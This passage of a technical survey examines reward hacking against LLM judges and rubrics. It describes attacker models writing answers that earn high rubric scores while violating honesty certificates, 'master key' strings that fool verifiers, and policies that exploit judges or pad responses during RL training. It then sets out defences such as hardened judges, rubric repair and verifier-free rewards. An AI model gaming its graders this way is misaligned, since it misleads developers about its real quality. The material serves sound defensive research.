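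A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric for this task. It found no trials in the documents, concluded that 0.0% was the only defensible figure for prevention, and assigned points for giving one number and for not hedging. The judge applied the rubric faithfully, giving 100 points out of 100 to an answer that stated 0.0% and 36 to the honest answer.

Qin and colleagues built 169 tasks of this kind, in which the evidence does not support the conclusion that the question demands. Each task comes with a *certificate*, a list of what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim. The test has four steps:

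1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to score as high as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this answer and a prepared honest answer under the rubric.
4. A checker, also Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and violates the certificate. The study tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks, and looked more closely at 45 hard ones. The table gives the share of successful attacks for five of the models. The last column is for rubrics the models wrote when also told to reward faithful use of the evidence.

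| Model that wrote the rubrics | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks | 45 hard tasks, extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% | not tested |

The first column gives the fairer estimate, because the researchers chose the hard tasks from those where attacks had already succeeded against at least two of three models' rubrics. Most successes came from questions with too little evidence or with conflicting sources. No attack succeeded on questions with a false premise against rubrics from three Claude models. The extra instruction lowered all three rates, but only Sonnet 5's drop was clearly larger than chance would explain, and that result was not corrected for the number of comparisons.

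For comparison, Qin and colleagues used a generic rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging. Attacks succeeded against it on 64% of the hard tasks, a lower rate than for seven of the eleven models' rubrics. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can use specific criteria to work out which claim to make. Rubrics derived directly from the certificates did not fail in any of 45 tasks, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the checker used the same certificates to decide which answers were violations.

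Whether a rubric can be exploited also depends partly on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, attacks succeeded against some rubrics and failed against others on 27 of the tasks. A developer who generates only one rubric per prompt may therefore train for hundreds of steps on an exploitable one. This is a reason to repair rubrics before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes.

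The measured rate of successful attacks depends heavily on which model checks for violations. Qin and colleagues kept one set of 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the checker. Claude Opus 5 found successful attacks on 33.3% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 75.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 66.7%. The other two models confirmed every attack that Opus 5 had flagged, so all three agree that the problem exists, but its frequency is uncertain by a factor of about two.

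The attacker reads the rubric and is told to exploit it, while a policy in training sees only rewards. To test the rubrics without an attacker, Qin and colleagues had a Claude Sonnet model answer 18 of the hard tasks five times each without seeing the rubric, then selected the highest-scoring answer for each task. The selected answer was honest on all 13 tasks where the model gave at least one honest answer. Selecting by score reduced the share of tasks with certificate violations to 27.8%, compared with 44.4% for answers picked at random. But choosing the best of five ordinary answers puts much less pressure on a rubric than reinforcement learning does. They did not train a policy on these rubrics, so it is unknown whether one would find the answers that the attacker found.

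## Making verifiers and rubrics harder to exploit

A developer who finds a policy exploiting its judge can change the judge's training, the form of its verdict, the number of judges or the rubric. Simpler steps, such as leaving the question out of the judge's prompt or using a stronger judge, reduced the problem in earlier experiments but did not end it. Training reinforces whatever errors remain, so removing a whole class of errors is much more useful than removing only the known instances.

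### Training a judge to reject empty answers

To counter master keys, Zhao and colleagues added to the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train a checker. They picked 20,000 of these examples at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence, which typically describes what the problem asks for without solving it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples. None of the ten master keys from their tests appears among the added sentences.

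The table compares the resulting judges, called Master-RM, with two models that were not trained on the added sentences. The false positive rates are for the ten master keys, and the last two columns give accuracy on real answers. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one key | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training as a judge | 12.6 | 31.0 | 89.1 | 80.2 |
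| Su and colleagues' checker, 7B | 1.1 | 11.5 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 94.5 | 84.4 |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 95.2 | 86.8 |

Su and colleagues' checker started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned from the same 160,000 examples, so the second and third rows differ mainly in the added sentences. Ordinary practice at grading seems to account for most of the drop in how often the judge was fooled, and the added sentences removed most of the remaining errors. The sentences didn't make the judge too strict, since its accuracy on real answers fell by half a point on one test and rose by about two points on the other.

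The examples added to Master-RM's training were all opening sentences, yet it also rejects punctuation and single words in other languages. But all of these answers lack content. Zhao and colleagues note that misleading cues can also come at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, and leave those to future research. Their main tests of Master-RM use fixed answers, not a policy in training.

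Li and colleagues tested Master-RM on a large set of newly found strings. At least one string fooled it on 9.6% of MATH problems, 8.9% of GSM8K problems, and 2.3% of both AIME problems and exam questions. The rates for Su and colleagues' checker were almost the same, at 10.8%, 9.2%, 2.3% and 2.5%. So the 20,000 added sentences gave hardly any extra protection against unfamiliar strings, although they had worked so well against the ten master keys. Both judges did far better than the general-purpose models, most of which accepted at least one string on nearly every question. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, neither judge accepted any of the resulting answers.

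### Hardened judges in repeated training runs

Li and colleagues also tested whether hardening a judge prevents collapse during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, and the rest were a mix of deceptive strings and realistic wrong answers. The untidy correct answers should keep the judge from learning to reject everything that looks unusual.

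They then trained policies with GRPO against both versions of the judge, using ten seeds per version on each of two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. With the ordinary judge, false positives came to dominate three of the ten runs on GSM8K and, as mentioned earlier, five of the ten on MATH. With the hardened judge, they dominated none.

If the two judges were equally safe, all five MATH collapses would occur under the ordinary judge about 1.6% of the time, and all three GSM8K collapses about 11% of the time. The MATH result is therefore fairly convincing by itself, and the GSM8K result adds some support. The hardened judge had no collapses in twenty runs, but its true collapse rate could still be as high as about 14%. Most other studies of these remedies include only one training run per setting, which is too few to estimate a collapse rate at all.

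How far hardening generalizes depends on the training examples. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Omni-Judge on a plain sample of deceptive strings, its acceptance of strings from the same pool fell from 99.1% to zero. On a separate pool, the rate was 30.4% before fine-tuning and 32.3% afterwards, so the judge had learned to reject only the kinds of string it had seen. Balancing the sample across nine kinds of string lowered the rate on the separate pool to 10.0%, but the balanced version still accepted 12.3% in a test with 3,954 strings found later. For Qwen3-30B, the judge in the training runs, plain and balanced samples worked about equally well in static tests.

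### A verifier that only gives a verdict

Another option is a discriminative verifier, which grades answers without writing out reasoning that a strange answer could disrupt. Huang and colleagues put the 3-billion-parameter xVerify behind a layer of rules, as in their other hybrid verifiers, and trained a policy on DeepscaleR. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, whereas the two had diverged with R1-Distill-Verifier.

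This result agrees with the static tests, in which xVerify accepted almost no deceptive answers. The tradeoff is that xVerify rejects more correct answers than General-Verifier does.

If xVerify is protected by not writing out its reasoning, then giving only a verdict prevents errors in which a judge's reasoning leads it to accept an opening brace. The evidence for this is thin, because Huang and colleagues used xVerify in only one training run, and their policies did not exploit General-Verifier either, although it writes out its reasoning. The master-key results suggest that training a model to grade may matter as much as keeping its output short. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train a reasoning judge and a verdict-only judge on the same labels and use each in several reinforcement-learning runs.

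### Using disagreement between two judges

Rubric judges differ in what they overrate. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical prompts and rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with each of five judges. With only the judge changed, the final HealthBench score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. No judge was best on every theme, so the researchers tried combining two.

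Their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), has two parts. Each judge rates the response from 1 to 5 against the whole rubric, and the script reads the probability the judge gave to each possible rating. From these probabilities it computes an average rating *E*ⱼ and a variance, and it gives more weight to the judge with the smaller variance:

$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j}$$

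Suppose one judge gives a probability of 0.9 to a rating of 4 and 0.1 to a rating of 5, while another is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their average ratings are 4.1 and 3.0, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.50. The reward is 0.74, which is slightly closer to the confident judge's rating than the plain average of 0.71 is.

The second part deals with disagreement between the judges. If the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average for the rest of the group. This gives the response an advantage of zero, so it doesn't affect the update. For medicine, the threshold is 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The two judges in the example differ by 1.1 points, so the response they rated stays in the update.

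Dropping responses on which the judges disagree, as RaRE does, should help against a response that fools only one judge. Suppose seven responses get a 2 from both judges, and an eighth gets a 5 from one and a 1 from the other. Averaging would give the eighth response a reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4, so GRPO would reinforce it with an advantage of +2.65, whereas RaRE drops it. But RaRE keeps a response that fools both judges, because they agree. It also doesn't penalize the responses it drops, so they do better than an honest answer that both judges rate below the group's average.

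The table gives Liu and colleagues' HealthBench scores. "Confidence weighting" is the first part of RaRE and "dropping" is the second.

| Judge or judges | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the best single judge | single rating | 0.339 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | plain average, dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | plain average, dropping | 0.295 |
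| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | confidence weighting, dropping | 0.364 |

Adding a second judge does not help by itself. Dropping helps with one pair, but it helps with the other only when combined with confidence weighting. The full method beats the best single judge by 2.5 points. GPT-4o-mini both graded these tests and supplied some of the rewards, but the full method also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded the same responses. On GPQA-Diamond, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that Liu and colleagues say is not significant across five training seeds.

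The search for the right threshold raises doubts about the medical result too. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no responses dropped, 0.273 with about 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% dropped, and 0.301 with 9% dropped. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would lower the score by four points when dropping 5% raises it. Two runs of the same method can probably differ by a few points, which is as much as RaRE's lead. Liu and colleagues also chose the medical threshold using prompts from the test itself.

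Their experiments do not directly measure whether RaRE reduces exploitation, since a better average score can also come from fewer ordinary grading errors. They acknowledge that biases shared by both judges remain, and they warn that dropping could discard cases in which one judge detects a safety problem that the other misses.

The same study includes a simpler fix for one exploit, a penalty that discourages the model from writing longer responses to raise its score. Training with GPT-4o-mini had increased the average response from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. With the penalty, responses averaged 1,815 characters and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314, though part of that gain probably came from the test cutting off long responses. The penalty removes the incentive to write more, but it doesn't address false claims or half-met criteria in short responses.

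### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the judge alone and changes which criteria count. At each training step, a random share of a prompt's criteria drops out of the reward, though at least three always remain. With *m*ₖ = 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Within a step, the method scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria because GRPO compares those scores with each other. The judge still grades the full list of criteria in one call, so this adds no judge calls.

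Hiding random criteria during training is based on *dropout* in neural networks, which switches off random units so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. The policy likewise cannot rely on a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to earn credit for organization. On average, hiding criteria does not change which responses do better before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It does add noise, most of all for a response whose lead rests on a single criterion. If half the criteria are hidden at random, a lead of 4 points from one criterion becomes either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2. A lead of 4 points from four one-point criteria has the same average but a standard deviation of only 1. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, offer this as motivation, not as a proven explanation.

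They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded responses on HealthBench-Hard for the medical runs and on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, for the science runs. The table gives Claude's scores, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter policy. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
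|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600 in science, the score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. GPT-4o-mini still credited many criteria that Claude rejected. Late in medical training, these made up 40.4% of criteria with the full rubric and 37.2% with half hidden. In science, they made up 37.3% and 29.5%, respectively.

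The peaks are close together, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from Rubric Dropout. In science, stopping then would also give a much better policy than any of the late ones. Rubric Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't afford the stronger judge needed to find the peak and doesn't trust a cheaper signal such as the self-internalization gap.

The researchers recommend hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria. With 60% hidden, the medical score late in training was half a point lower than with the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. They report gains of up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The 3-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 26.2% with half the criteria hidden and 23.2% with none hidden, but the other run with half hidden scored 23.1%. The medical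 evidence is therefore weak, since two runs of the same method differed by as much as the reported gain. The science gains are more believable because they are larger and appear at all three policy sizes, though each rests on a single run.

A rubric may also contain near-duplicates. One medical rubric in the study, about the usual age for a childhood elbow injury, has several criteria with slightly different wording that require the same age range. If three criteria express one requirement and each is hidden with probability 0.5, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording before training and hides each group as a unit, so the requirement is hidden half the time. It raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy and uses the lower of the two ordinary runs. Averaging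 both runs of each method reduces that gain to about 0.9.

Rubric Dropout works best against shortcuts tied to a particular criterion. It does not fix a judge that gives credit for half-met criteria throughout the rubric, because the judge will make the same error on the criteria that remain. Hiding criteria also cannot make a rubric cover something its author left out.

### Repairing the rubric before training

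Omissions are what Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find. In one of their examples, a question asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. A response that names Paris but places France's capital in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such responses before training and revises the rubric in rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
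2. The verifier grades the response. The attack continues only if it receives full marks.
3. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change that would catch this flaw and similar ones.
5. The verifier grades the response again, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria have survived. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the flawed response now loses marks and the reviewer approves.

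The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. The average rubric hardly grows (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one set of prompts), so most repairs make existing criteria more precise.

Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on fixed pairs of responses, counting how often the better response scored higher. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt, 74.0% for the best competing method, and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to include a flaw. An actual flawed response lets the other models check that the problem exists before they change anything.

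They then used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though often by a small margin. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for response length, it beat the best competing method by 1.5 points for the weakest model and 0.3 for the strongest. It also had the highest average on HealthBench-Hard for all three models, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, although the training requests were not medical.

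Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. The advantage remains after correcting for length and style, so the simplest kinds of padding don't explain it. But the researchers do not compare the training reward with a held-out judge's scores over time, so the gains could also come from rubrics that measure quality more accurately.

Each repair starts from a particular flaw and covers a wider class only if the repair model words the new criterion broadly enough. For example, a criterion on the location of Paris would miss a false claim about its population, but one that forbids false statements would cover both location and population errors if the judge can detect them. The quality judge, the attacker and the repair model are all the same underlying model, so a mistake that this model doesn't detect will never trigger a repair.

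### Giving the judge less to decide and less to see

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from Huawei, uses programs to check some rubric criteria, as described earlier. A language model first has to extract the relevant value from the response, such as a time or the coordinates of an object in an image. The model is not given the correct value, so it cannot copy it.

In Huang and colleagues' opening-brace example, the judge credited the policy with the reference answer. A judge that had never seen the reference could not have made that mistake. When a program can check the criteria, keeping the reference from the judge therefore prevents this whole class of error rather than only blocking known tricks.

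The model might still solve the problem itself and report its own solution as the policy's. The tasks in this study are questions about images, so Huawei's researchers prevent this by hiding the image from the model as well. In a text-only task, the question may contain everything needed to solve it, so a developer would have to hide the question or accept some risk. A judge that sees a reference still grades the criteria that require an understanding of language, so the usual weaknesses remain for those criteria.

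The method also keeps a response's strengths from making up for serious faults. If a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them, its reward is zero. In the earlier fever example, the response that recommended aspirin would score zero if avoiding aspirin were an essential criterion, and the blank response would score zero if listing the urgent signs were essential. However, GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when every response fails an essential criterion.

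Huawei's researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter vision model on three collections of questions and compared the method with ordinary RLVR. Average accuracy over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4% to 77.7% with one collection, from 76.4% to 78.1% with another and from 77.4% to 78.2% with the third. They also report that extraction with hidden targets reduced false positives in separate tests on failed responses. For every run, they reported the checkpoint that scored highest on the same 15 benchmarks. This treats both methods alike but hides any decline late in training, when policies in other studies began to exploit their judges.

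### Costs and kinds of evidence

Most of these remedies cost little during training, because the extra work comes beforehand. The table sets out the costs and the tests.

| Remedy | Work before training | Extra work during training | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master-RM | 20,000 short examples, fine-tuning | none | fixed answers |
| Li and colleagues' hardened judge | 10,000 examples, fine-tuning | none | fixed answers; ten training runs on each of two problem sets |
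| xVerify behind rules | none with the published model | a second check of answers that rules reject | fixed answers; one training run |
| RaRE | choosing judges and a threshold | a second judge for every response | training, with five seeds in science |
| Rubric Dropout | none, or grouping similar criteria | none | training, nearly all single runs |
| RubricArmor | several rounds of model calls per rubric | none | fixed pairs; training with three policies |
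| Robust rubric rewards | writing detailed rubrics, training the judge | extraction and program checks | fixed answers; training on three collections |

Work before training can still take many model calls. A RubricArmor round with a successful attack and repair takes at least six. Yang and colleagues' training runs graded 48,000 responses (eight for each of 2,000 prompts, three times over). Four such rounds for every prompt would take at least another 48,000 calls, as many as the training needed if the verifier grades a whole rubric in one call. A longer run would spread these extra calls over more responses, while RaRE's second judge adds the same number of calls at every step. Still, a second cheap judge costs much less than a strong one. At the prices given in the *Rubric Dropout* study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the study used Claude only for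 periodic checks.

Training a policy with a remedy does not always test whether the remedy prevents exploitation. Li and colleagues checked whether rewarded answers were correct, Huang and colleagues compared the reward with GPT-4o's grades, and *Rubric Dropout* tracked a stronger judge's scores throughout training. The training results for RaRE, RubricArmor and robust rubric rewards are mainly final benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues describe RubricArmor as complementary to Rubric Dropout because RubricArmor repairs the criteria before training and Rubric Dropout varies them during training, but they did not test the two together.

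## Rewards computed without a verifier

The remedies described so far all use a language model to grade answers. Another approach removes this verifier and rewards the policy's reasoning according to the probability that the policy itself assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. No model reads the policy's answer and judges it, so there is no verdict for a master key to manipulate.

### The probability of the reference answer

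Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version of this idea VeriFree. For a question *x* with the reference answer *y*\*, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes its reasoning *z* and stops where the final answer would begin.
2. A script inserts the reference answer at that point.
3. The policy processes the whole text once, without generating anything, and the script multiplies the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens of the reference.

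The product is the reward for the reasoning, and training maximizes its average:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

If the correct answer has only one possible wording, ordinary RLVR maximizes the same quantity as VeriFree. Suppose that, after some reasoning, the policy would write the reference answer 60% of the time. RLVR samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The expected update is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's update never has higher variance, because it removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

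VeriFree's update has two parts. One makes the reasoning more likely if its reward is above the average for the other attempts at the question. The other makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Suppose the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the correct answer is 6. Some earlier methods trained the model to write 6 after such reasoning as strongly as after sound reasoning. VeriFree gives this case little weight because a model that has just written 7 is unlikely to continue with 6.

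### Averaging instead of multiplying

One improbable token can bring a product close to zero. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, therefore average the probabilities *p*ₜ of the reference's tokens. They also subtract *r*′, the same average computed without any reasoning, so that the policy earns nothing for an answer that was already probable:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t} p_t, \qquad \hat{r} = \max(0,\ r - r')$$

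In the paper's example, the three tokens of a reference answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315. This fivefold difference comes entirely from the first token, which might just be a word where the policy prefers a synonym. The averages are 0.537 and 0.550. If *r*′ is 0.40, subtracting it gives rewards of 0.137 and 0.150.

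The correction affects training only when *r* − *r*′ is negative and the formula raises it to zero. Otherwise it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, because all attempts at a question have the same *r*′. Even so, leaving it out lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, and by 2.4 on Minerva Math. Averaging mattered far more. Using the likelihood of the whole reference as the reward gave a TheoremQA score of 33.5% instead of 55.4%, below the 41.4% before training.

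Averaging the token probabilities also has a weakness, because it gives credit for the easy parts of an answer. Suppose the reference is "12 metres north", with one token per word. Reasoning that arrives at 15 metres north might give the tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98. Reasoning that arrives at the right distance might give them 0.80, 0.40 and 0.60, because the policy would often write "12 m to the north" instead. The average is higher for the wrong reasoning (0.66) than for the right reasoning (0.60), while the products, 0.01 and 0.19, rank them correctly.

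### Comparisons with verifier-based training

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, once with VeriFree and once with rewards from General-Reasoner's verifier. The table gives accuracy in percent on two multiple-choice tests.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, before | SuperGPQA, verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
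|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree does about as well as training with the verifier, or slightly better, and it does not need a second model in memory. But the researchers kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, and the assumption of a single wording is most plausible for such short answers. The verifier runs also included General-Reasoner's length penalty, which can lower the reward for correct answers.

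Yu and colleagues compared methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the average over seven tests, including the four shown.

| Method | Source of reward | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | TheoremQA | Minerva Math | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 45.3 | 32.4 | 41.4 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
| RLVR | rules | 55.1 | 36.2 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 52.6 |
| General-Reasoner | verifier model | 55.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
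| VeriFree | probability, product | 53.8 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | probability, average | 56.0 | 37.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 53.6 |

RLPR's 1.6-point lead over General-Reasoner can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the two also differ in their training questions. RLPR used only the non-mathematical part of General-Reasoner's collection, after GPT-4.1 had removed the easy questions. In a cleaner comparison, RLPR leads rule-based rewards by 1.0 point, and by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 on a small Gemma model. VeriFree's low score comes from a rerun by the developers of a competing method, on a different base model from the one Zhou and colleagues used, so it doesn't settle which of the two methods is better.

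Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared several probability-based rewards with an ordinary binary reward for matching the reference in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on each of two sets of short-answer mathematics problems, with two runs per setting. In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, no probability-based reward beat the binary one by more than 1.6 points. In the fourth, the gains were between 2 and 4 points. On short answers, a probability can replace a check with little or no loss of accuracy, but the improvement is usually small.

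### Correct answers in other words

VeriFree's equivalence with RLVR fails when an answer has more than one correct form. Suppose the reference is 8/5. After sound reasoning, the policy writes 1.6 with probability 0.70 and 8/5 with probability 0.25. It is right 95% of the time, but the reward is only 0.25 because it counts only the probability of 8/5. After worse reasoning, the policy writes 8/5 with probability 0.40 and is otherwise wrong. The reward is then 0.40, so the update favors the worse reasoning.

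A policy can avoid this by learning to write answers the way the references do. Zhou and colleagues found that the problem was small in mathematics, where adding other correct forms of the answer to 12,000 MATH problems improved accuracy only slightly. Answers in ordinary language vary more. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example of whether quantum physics is deterministic, where the reference answer is "No" but the policy might write "Quantum physics is not deterministic."

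Their reward takes the policy's own answer *a* into account. The policy writes *M* pieces of reasoning, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ, and the reward for *a* is

$$\rho(a, y^*) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j, x)\,\pi(y^* \mid s_j, x)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j, x)}$$

This is the average probability of the reference, weighted toward reasoning that would also lead to *a*. An answer scores well if the same reasoning tends to produce both it and the reference. Xiao and colleagues report that 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on general questions with this reward had higher average scores than those trained with either VeriFree or General-Reasoner's verifier.

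The formula can also reward wrong answers. For a counting problem whose answer is 14, the policy earned 0.752 for answering 14, 0.313 for 13 and almost nothing for 94. If no attempt in a group answers 14, the update reinforces 13. A policy that never words its answers like the reference still earns close to zero, because every term in the numerator contains the reference's probability.

### Long references

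When the reference is a proof or an essay, the product of its token probabilities becomes too small to be useful. If each token of a 200-token reference has a probability of about one third, the product is roughly 10⁻⁹⁵. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls log-probabilities generally more practical for long references.

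Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on NuminaProof, a set of theorems with proofs, and on Alpaca, a set of general requests with mostly long answers. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference text, so lower is better. Each count of reasoning tokens includes about five for formatting. In the last row, the model learned to imitate the references directly, without reasoning.

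| Training | NuminaProof, perplexity | NuminaProof, reasoning tokens | Alpaca, perplexity | Alpaca, reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability, product (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Probability, average (as in RLPR) | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| Imitation | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

The model learned nothing about proofs from VeriFree's reward and got worse on Alpaca. The other two rewards only matched imitation, and the policy nearly stopped reasoning. In the untrained model, the reference had a higher log-probability when the reasoning was shorter, which probably started the decline in reasoning length. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier study eventually beat imitation on long answers, with about ten times as much training.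 Their own test also measures only how well the model predicts one reference text, so a better proof in different words would not count.

*NOVER* (2025) reports much better results on free-form tasks such as story writing and explaining scientific questions. Its reward ranks the attempts at a question by the perplexity of the reference answer given each one, so even tiny differences provide a training signal. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 47.3% on seven sets of tasks, compared with 38.9% after imitation training.

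One reason for the difference may be that NOVER divides the log-probability by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning. At the same log-probability, 1,000 tokens of reasoning get a lower perplexity, and therefore a better rank, than 100 tokens. This would work against the collapse in reasoning that Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw, but it also rewards padding. NOVER gives a separate bonus to attempts that are both shorter and better than others, which reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it.

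### Long reasoning

Even with a short reference, the reward may become less informative as the reasoning gets longer. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. As the reasoning grew, rewards for attempts that ended in right answers and those that ended in wrong ones moved closer together, and rewards within a group varied less. GRPO's normalization then magnifies differences that have little to do with quality.

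The paper also gives a proof, but it assumes that the part of the reward specific to each piece of reasoning evens out when the reasoning is very long, which is much of what the proof is meant to explain. The measurements are better evidence, though they may partly reflect question difficulty, since hard questions tend to produce long reasoning and leave the policy unsure of any answer.

Kao and colleagues' remedy skips more of the questions on which the policy's immediate answer is uncertain. It also penalizes the longer attempts when a whole group is long and its rewards are nearly equal. The penalty gives GRPO a training signal in these groups, but one that only favors shorter attempts. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the remedy raised RLPR's average over seven tests from 56.2% to 58.0%, and after 320 steps the policy had generated 62% fewer tokens. But accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 43.4% to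 40.7%, and they suspect that the policy had too little practice on problems that need long reasoning.

### Can the policy still exploit the reward?

When the correct answer is short and can be worded only one way, VeriFree's reward is the policy's probability of answering correctly. The policy can raise this reward on a question only by becoming more likely to get it right. If it writes a colon instead of reasoning, it earns only what it would earn by guessing. This rules out the collapses in which a verifier accepted empty answers. But like an ordinary answer check, the reward does not ensure sound reasoning, and it depends on the reference answer being correct.

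The guarantee is weaker outside that case. RLPR's average can rank a wrong answer above a right one, as in the example with the distances. RLPR also updates the policy on its whole response, including the final answer, although the reward depends only on the reasoning and the reference. If the reasoning makes the reference fairly probable but the policy happens to write a wrong answer, the update can reinforce that answer too.

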